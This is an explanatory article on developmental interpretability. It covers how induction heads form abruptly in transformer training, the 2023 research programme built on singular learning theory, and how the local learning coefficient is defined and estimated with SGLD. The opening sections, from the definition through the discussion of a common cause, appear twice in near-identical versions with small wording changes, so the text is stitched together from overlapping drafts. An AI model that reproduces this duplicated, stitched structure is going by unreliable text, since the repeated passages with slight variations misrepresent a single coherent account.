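# Developmental interpretability and stagewise reorganization in transformer training

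## What is developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Most interpretability work tries to work out how a finished model computes its answers. Developmental interpretability instead follows a model through training, looks for periods when its internal organisation changes, and tries to identify what formed in each. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a field of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Its best-known example is the induction circuit, a small mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, which appears rather suddenly early in the training of language models.

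### How a language model works and trains

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. When it falls by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct token rises by about 10% on (geometric) average.

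For each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

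Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and copies information from them into the current position's stream. The head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. Most transformers also have MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position on its own. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLP layers, because they are much easier to analyze.

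Training normally overwrites the weights, so researchers who want to study the process save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run any test on it that they can run on the finished network.

### The induction circuit

Take the text "the cat sat down and then the". The last time "the" appeared, "cat" followed, so "cat" is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two attention heads in different layers can make this guess together:

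1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "cat" it attends to "the", and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "cat" now holds two facts: the token here is "cat", and the token before it was "the".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the final "the". The query encodes the current token, while the keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote. The best match is the position that "the" preceded, which is the position of "cat".
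3. The induction head attends to that position and copies "cat" into the stream at the end of the text, which raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

One layer isn't enough for this. A head computes an attention score only from the stream at the position where it computes the query and the stream at the position it might attend to. In the first layer, the stream at "cat" contains nothing about its neighbour, so no head there can single out "the token that came after an earlier 'the'". Putting both heads in the same layer doesn't help, because heads in a layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models amount to tables of statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, and about "skip-trigrams", in which a token earlier in the text changes the odds of what follows the current one.

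The induction rule is more general than any such table because it applies to any pair of tokens that recurs, so it can be tested on random text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give a model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and raises the probability of that token ("copying"). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot meet these criteria merely by favouring plausible continuations.

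In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how well this account describes real heads in two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. The idealised pattern avoided 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule avoided about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The account is therefore nearly complete for the first step and a good approximation for the second. The mechanism can also differ between models. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism that works through the positions of tokens.

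### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. They tracked 34 transformers through training, one run per model, from one-layer models up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They scored in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the intervening text helped the model more.

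The score changed abruptly in a window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (the paper gives 1 to 3 billion for its small models). The gap was under 0.15 nats before the window, then rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the correct token gets about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, briefly steepened. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

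In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name the passage repeats. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". An induction head would produce both effects.

Coincidence in time is still weak evidence of cause, especially for the large models. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for each small model, so two events could easily seem simultaneous. In the small models, the learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the transition window, although Olsson and colleagues don't think any scheduled change caused the transition. The same transition appeared when they trained small models on a different dataset, made up only of books.

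Two interventions go further. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns in training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", the key at "cat" already contains some information about "the", so no previous-token head is necessary. One-layer models now went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary ones. If induction were only one of several large contributors, one might have expected only part of the improvement to come earlier.

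The second intervention was ablation, which means removing a component's output to see how much the model's predictions depend on it. The team ran a checkpoint once and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to use their recorded patterns. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. The method understates the previous-token head's role in the circuit, because that head contributes through the attention patterns that the second run holds fixed. For small models with MLP layers, the result is harder to interpret because removing a head can also disturb an MLP layer that depends on it. Ablating every head at every checkpoint takes more compute as models grow, and the team did no ablations on the full-scale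 models.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "mechanistic" entry for large models rests partly on examples. In the 40-layer model, some heads that pass the random-token test also do something more abstract. When given a sentence in English, French and German, one such head attends to the word in the earlier language that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Such examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute a lot in large models, but they don't show how much.

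The most serious alternative explanation is a common cause. In this window, a model may acquire a general ability to combine heads across layers, which makes several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. Larger models have more heads and so more room for the other mechanisms. The score alone would not make me more confident in the large-model claim.

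## What is developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Most interpretability work tries to work out how a finished model computes its answers. Developmental interpretability instead follows a model through training, looks for periods when its internal organisation changes, and tries to identify what formed in each. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a field of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The best-known example of a structure that forms this way is the induction circuit, a small mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, which appears rather suddenly early in the training of language models.

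### How a language model works and trains

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rises by a factor of about 1.1.

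A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The list starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

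Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and copies information from them into the current position's stream. The head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. Most transformers also have MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position on its own. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

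Training overwrites a model's weights, so researchers who want to study the process save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run any test on it that they can run on the finished network.

### The induction circuit

Take the text "the cat sat down and then the". The last time "the" appeared, "cat" followed, so "cat" is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two attention heads in different layers can make this guess together:

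1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "cat" it attends to "the", and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "cat" now holds two facts: the token here is "cat", and the token before it was "the".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the final "the". The query encodes the current token, while the keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote. The best match is the position right after the first "the", which is the position of "cat".
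3. The induction head attends to that position and copies "cat" into the stream at the end of the text, which raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

One layer isn't enough for this. A head computes each attention score only from the streams at two positions, the one it attends from and the one it might attend to. In the first layer, the stream at "cat" contains nothing about its neighbour, so no head there can single out "the token that came after an earlier 'the'". Putting both heads in the same layer doesn't help, because heads in a layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models amount to tables of statistics on which token tends to follow which, plus "skip-trigrams", in which a token somewhere earlier in the text changes the odds of what follows the current one.

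The induction rule is more general than any such table because it applies to any pair of tokens that recurs, so it can be tested on random text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give a model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and raises the probability of the token it attends to ("copying"). Using random tokens rules out the possibility that the head merely favours plausible continuations.

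In two-layer attention-only models, this account captures nearly all of the previous-token head's behaviour and most of the induction head's. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported this check in a comment that appears with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, it avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule avoided about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The mechanism can also differ between models. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism that uses the positions of tokens.

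### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, meaning a model's tendency to predict better as it sees more of a text. They tracked 34 transformers through training, one run per model, from one-layer models up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the intervening text helped more.

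The score changed abruptly in a window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (the paper gives 1 to 3 billion for its small models). The gap was under 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct token got about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, briefly steepened. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

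In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name the passage repeats. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" until then. An induction head would produce both effects.

Coincidence in time is still weak evidence of cause, especially for the large models. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for each small model, so two events could easily seem simultaneous. In the small models, the learning rate was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of their transition window, although Olsson and colleagues don't think any scheduled change caused the transition. The same transition also appeared when they trained small models on a different dataset that contained only books.

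Two interventions go further. In one, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the head learns in training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", the key at "cat" already includes some information about "the", so the circuit doesn't need a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary ones did. If induction were only one of several large contributors, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time.

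The other intervention was ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see how much the model's predictions depend on it. The team ran a checkpoint once and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns forced on the other heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads between the start of the abrupt change and the end of training. The method mostly misses the previous-token head's contribution to the circuit, which runs through the attention patterns that the second run holds fixed. The result is harder to interpret for small models with MLP layers, because removing a head can also disturb an MLP layer that depends on it. Ablating every head at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute in larger models, and the team has no ablations for the full-scale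 models.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the 40-layer model, some heads that pass the random-token test also do something more abstract. When a sentence appears in English, French and German, one of these heads attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Such examples are part of the case that induction heads contribute substantially to the behavior of large models, which they make plausible without showing how large the contribution is.

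The most serious alternative explanation is a common cause. In this window, a model may acquire a general ability to combine heads across layers, which makes several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. Larger models have more heads and so more room for the other mechanisms. The timing also varies. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads.

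### The 2023 research programme

Olsson's team treated the abrupt change mainly as evidence about a mechanism. A year later, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) made such changes the object of study. Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden wrote the proposal after a first summit between researchers in singular learning theory and in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend). They named the induction-head result as one of their two main motivating examples. They took the word "developmental" from biology, which explains an organism partly by following the key steps in its growth from the embryo onwards.

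Mechanistic interpretability usually breaks a fully trained network down into features, the properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, the connected components that compute with those features. Hoogland and colleagues proposed to understand the network one transition at a time during training, then combine the results. This approach relies on each transition involving much less than the whole network. They listed several ways it could fail. Most important structure might form gradually, without transitions. Transitions might happen almost constantly, or each might involve most of the model, so studying them separately would not simplify the problem. Or researchers might understand many transitions but be unable to combine them into an account of the final model.

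The practical aim was safety, and Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Even without prevention, knowing when a structural change happened, and in which weights, would tell people who test models when and where to look. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the proposal that this undersold the idea. He wrote that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to extrapolate, and that extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves.

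In singular learning theory, "transition" has a stricter meaning than in the induction-head work. It refers to a sudden shift, as more data comes in, in the Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over all possible weight settings. A training run follows a single path through those settings and doesn't produce a distribution. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the abrupt changes people see in training are still transitions in the strict sense, but they called the status of the link unclear. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later named this gap as one of two missing pieces in the theory. She also doubted that transitions should be central, since the theory might explain how networks generalise to new data whether or not they learn in jumps.

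Hoogland said in a podcast interview that by late 2024 the work had split into two parts (AXRP, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, 2024). Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus, the research organisation that Hoogland directs, worked on applying the tools to the largest models as quickly as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers outside this programme are also interested in training itself. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" that would describe training through coarse, measurable quantities and relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology.

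Developmental interpretability uses a coarse measure called the local learning coefficient (LLC), which captures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. Researchers estimate the LLC at many training checkpoints and mark a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly plateaus. In one small language model, this gives five stages. But a boundary doesn't by itself show what changed inside the network. The model might be strengthening an existing arrangement or moving a computation to different components or features.

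Behaviour may also fail to show whether stage boundaries mark a rebuilding of a model's internal concepts. The in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats long after the abrupt change, but Olsson and colleagues warned that the mechanisms behind a constant score could still change. They were more confident that induction heads explain in-context learning at the transition than at the end of training. If stage boundaries do mark such a rebuilding, a researcher who has identified a circuit or a feature before a boundary may need to check it again afterwards. Naomi Saphra, in a proposal that Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged as related to theirs, had already advised running any analysis of a trained model on several intermediate checkpoints too. If stage boundaries are as meaningful as developmental interpretability researchers hope, they could use them to choose those checkpoints.

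## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the set of low-loss weight settings around a network's current weights shrinks as the loss cutoff gets stricter. If the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, the set shrinks slowly, the LLC is low, and the network is highly degenerate. Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a whole model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single weight setting in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks, so that researchers could compare checkpoints.

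### The volume law

Let $w$ stand for all of a network's weights and $L(w)$ for the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution and not just over a training set. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum, a setting that no nearby setting improves on. Draw a small ball around $w^*$ and choose a tolerance $\epsilon$. The volume $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of all settings in the ball whose loss is less than $L(w^*) + \epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, it follows the law

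$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The positive constant $c$ depends on details such as the size of the ball. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number, and when it equals 1 the logarithm drops out.

Some small loss functions, each with its minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves:

- $L = w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, so $V = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by about 0.71.
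- $L = w^4$. Now $V = 2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by about 0.84, so more of the good settings survive.
- $L = (u+v)^2$. Only the sum of the two weights matters. The good settings form a strip along the line $u + v = 0$. Its width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and its length depends only on the ball, so $\lambda = 1/2$, the same as for a single weight.
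- $L = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The good settings fill a ball of radius $\epsilon^{1/2}$ in $d$ dimensions, so $\lambda = d/2$.

The last case is typical of what statisticians call a regular model, in which different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. For regular models the LLC is half the number of parameters, $d/2$. Neural networks aren't regular, and for them $d/2$ is only an upper limit.

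The logarithm matters when low-loss regions cross. For $L = u^2v^2$, the loss is zero along both axes, and the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a thickened cross. Within the square from $-1$ to $1$, its area is $4\epsilon^{1/2}(1 + \tfrac12 \log 1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as an amount of information. When $m = 1$, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the good region each time the tolerance halves. That is half a bit for $w^2$ and a quarter of a bit for $w^4$.

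The LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model, which can differ from the complexity of the task. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity function has an LLC of 1/2, while the lookup table has an LLC of only 1/16. They call the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly. Still, a fall in the LLC doesn't by itself show that a network has switched to what a person would call a simpler algorithm.

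### Why second derivatives aren't enough

An older measure of a minimum's flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. Its rank is the number of directions with non-zero curvature, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures.

The losses $L = u^2 + v^4$ and $L = u^2$ have the same Hessian at the origin, with rank 1 and trace 2. But their LLCs are 3/4 and 1/2, because the weight $v$ contributes 1/4 to the first, where the loss is quartic in $v$, and nothing to the second, where $v$ has no effect. The LLC therefore captures a difference that second derivatives at a point miss, between a loss that rises very slowly in some direction and one that doesn't rise.

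The trace also changes when the function is multiplied by a constant, but the LLC does not. The trace is 2 for $w^2$ and 200 for $100w^2$, while both have an LLC of 1/2. The steeper function has a tenth of the volume at every tolerance, but halving the tolerance shrinks both volumes by the same proportion.

Some Hessian measures are undefined at minima where the curvature is zero in even one direction. For example, the Laplace approximation, a standard tool for comparing minima, includes the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, and the determinant is zero at these minima.

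Rescaling creates a further problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If you divide one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and multiply the next layer's weights by the same number, such a network still computes the same function. The rescaling changes the Hessian but not the LLC, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two fixed bounds. Those factors can change $c$ but not the exponent.

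Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested whether estimates of the coefficient share its invariance to rescaling. They rescaled small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same within statistical error. To get this result, they set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right adjustment, so the sampler would have to learn it.

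### From a volume to an estimate

Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions, but one can recover the exponent by randomly perturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

The excess loss of a setting $w$ is $K = L(w) - L(w^*)$. We draw settings near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-aK}$ for some large number $a$. If the volume of settings with excess loss below $K$ grows like $K^\lambda$, the excess loss of a draw has a density proportional to $K^{\lambda - 1}e^{-aK}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/a$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $a$ gives $\lambda$.

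The estimator of Lau and colleagues has this form, with $a = n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the average loss on them, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a localized posterior, a probability distribution concentrated near the checkpoint:

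$$p(w) \propto \exp\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\big)$$

The first term makes settings with low loss more likely to be drawn. The second pulls the draws back towards $w^*$, and a larger localization strength $\gamma$ makes the pull stronger. Lau and colleagues derive the estimator from the free energy, a score that combines a region's loss with its LLC. They replace the theory's ball with this pull because it is much easier to sample with. They conjecture, without a full proof, that the coefficient stays the same under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

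To draw from this distribution, they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is roughly gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint, with $w = w^*$.
2. Pick a random minibatch of training examples. Record the loss $L_B(w)$ on it and compute the gradient.
3. Update the weights by $w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w - w^*)\right] + \xi$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\eta$ in every coordinate.
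4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually thousands of times.
5. Discard the early losses, from before the recorded loss levelled off, and average the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by $n\beta$.

Each step costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

### What the settings do

Sample size $n$ and inverse temperature $\beta$ affect the estimate through their product $n\beta$. The theoretically recommended setting is $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000 for a million examples. The average excess loss is about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so for a network with an LLC of 1,000 it would be about 0.014. A larger product lowers this average, so the estimate reflects the loss landscape closer to the minimum.

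The localization strength $\gamma$ controls how far the draws can move from the checkpoint. If $\gamma$ is too small, the sampler may drift into a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too large, the localizing term overwhelms the gradient and the estimate no longer reflects the loss landscape. Lau and colleagues suggest values between 1 and 10 for difficult cases. The theoretical LLC involves a similar choice, the radius of the ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of a region is the smallest LLC of any point in it, so a larger ball can give a lower value.

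In Furman and Lau's experience, step size is the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully in the time available and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the sampler becomes numerically unstable and the estimate is too high or fails. To check the step size, they compute the probability that an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), would accept each step, and they recommend keeping the average between 0.9 and 0.95. The chain also has to run until the recorded loss is flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

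### A finite estimate depends on curvature

One quadratic direction is enough to show how the settings affect an estimate, even with perfect sampling. Let $L = \tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature, and write $a$ for $n\beta$. The localized posterior is then a Gaussian with variance $1/(a\mu + \gamma)$. The average excess loss is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times this variance, so

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a\mu}{a\mu + \gamma}$$

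The true LLC is 1/2 for any positive $\mu$. With $a = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate is about 0.495 for $\mu = 1$, but only 0.25 for $\mu = 0.01$ and 0.005 for $\mu = 0.0001$. A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate when its curvature is well above $\gamma/a$ and almost nothing when it is well below. Raising $a$ lowers this threshold, and the estimate approaches 1/2 as $a$ grows.

In a network whose loss is close to quadratic, the estimate is the sum of such terms over all directions. It can therefore rise during training just because some directions become more sharply curved, even if the theoretical LLC stays the same. An estimate of 0.25 in one direction might come from a quartic or from a shallow quadratic.

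Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, gives the general version of this formula and tests the crossing example, $u^2v^2$. With $a = 10{,}000$ and a weak spring, the exact target for the average is 0.43, although the true LLC is 0.5. The gap closes only logarithmically as $a$ grows. Cai placed the centre of the spring slightly off the minimum and varied its strength, $\gamma$. The estimate, measured from the known minimum loss, was 1.73 at $\gamma = 400$, 0.33 at $\gamma = 25$ and about 0.39 for all values of 1 or less. The estimate was therefore stable over a wide range of settings but still below the theoretical value.

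### Tests against known values

For most networks nobody knows the true LLC, because computing it exactly takes difficult algebraic geometry. Deep linear networks are an exception, because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its loss landscape is degenerate.

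Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, created training data from each network's outputs, and compared the SGLD estimate with the value from Aoyagi's formula. The current version of the paper by Lau and colleagues reports the same experiment.

| Approximate number of weights | Layers | Layer widths | Training examples | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
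| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 million | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates follow the theoretical values closely across this range, whether the sampler starts at the exact solution or at one found by ordinary training. Both papers plot the relative errors but don't summarize them in a single number. Some chains diverged, and the researchers tuned the settings once per size class, not for each network.

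In a separate test on a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the whole dataset at every step. The two methods gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. This suggests that minibatches introduce little error, but it doesn't show that either method finds the true LLC of a nonlinear network. Furman and Lau claim accuracy only for linear networks.

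One weakness of the comparison with Aoyagi's formula is that the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, while the experiment measures the LLC at one random solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the true LLC at that solution. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but didn't know whether they were.

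The other weakness is the choice of test case. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks the LLC always equals half the codimension of the set of perfect solutions, meaning half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set. In general the LLC can be lower. For $w^4$, the only perfect solution is a single point on a line, so half the codimension is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Deep linear networks contain nothing like this, so the validation provides little evidence about quartic directions, which are one of the main reasons for preferring the LLC to the Hessian.

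### Comparing samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a better benchmark by generating solutions whose exact LLC they could compute. They generated "special" solutions, the most degenerate ones a network has, for networks of up to about 100 million weights. They also generated "generic" solutions, which are usually less degenerate, but computing the exact LLC of these requires so much computation that they stopped at about 10,000 weights.

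Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each could get the average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to notice, since it gives absurd values or none when its step size is too large.

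They saw similar behaviour in a four-layer attention-only transformer, where they estimated LLCs for individual attention heads during training. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. No exact LLC values exist for this model, so the test measured the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy.

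The samplers' errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers were too high at generic solutions. If the same biases hold during training, they would tend to exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate checkpoints, but not reverse it.

Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling with SGLD as an open theoretical problem. They show that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. With two or more layers, its gradient therefore grows faster than linearly with distance, which violates an assumption of the usual proofs that SGLD converges.

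### Checkpoints that aren't minima

All of the theory above applies at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training generally isn't at one, since the loss is still falling. This is the main objection to using LLC curves to study development, and it can be stated precisely.

Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature. The sampler slides downhill until the spring stops it, and its average loss ends up below the checkpoint's. Cai calculates the resulting estimate as

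$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

With $a = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, a slope of 0.01 contributes $-1$ to the estimated LLC, though a true LLC cannot be negative. This is twice the size of the largest contribution a quadratic direction can make. The error comes mainly from long, gentle slopes. If the same direction also has a curvature of 1, the slope subtracts only about 0.005, because the sampler soon reaches the bottom.

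Cai measured the effect in five small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. After one pass through the training data, the standard estimate averaged about $-3{,}161$. It became positive between the eighth and ninth passes, then reached about 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100.

A slope in the loss can lower the estimate. The problem is obvious when the estimate is negative, but a positive estimate may also be too low. As training slows and the slope shrinks, the estimate can rise even if the degeneracy hasn't changed.

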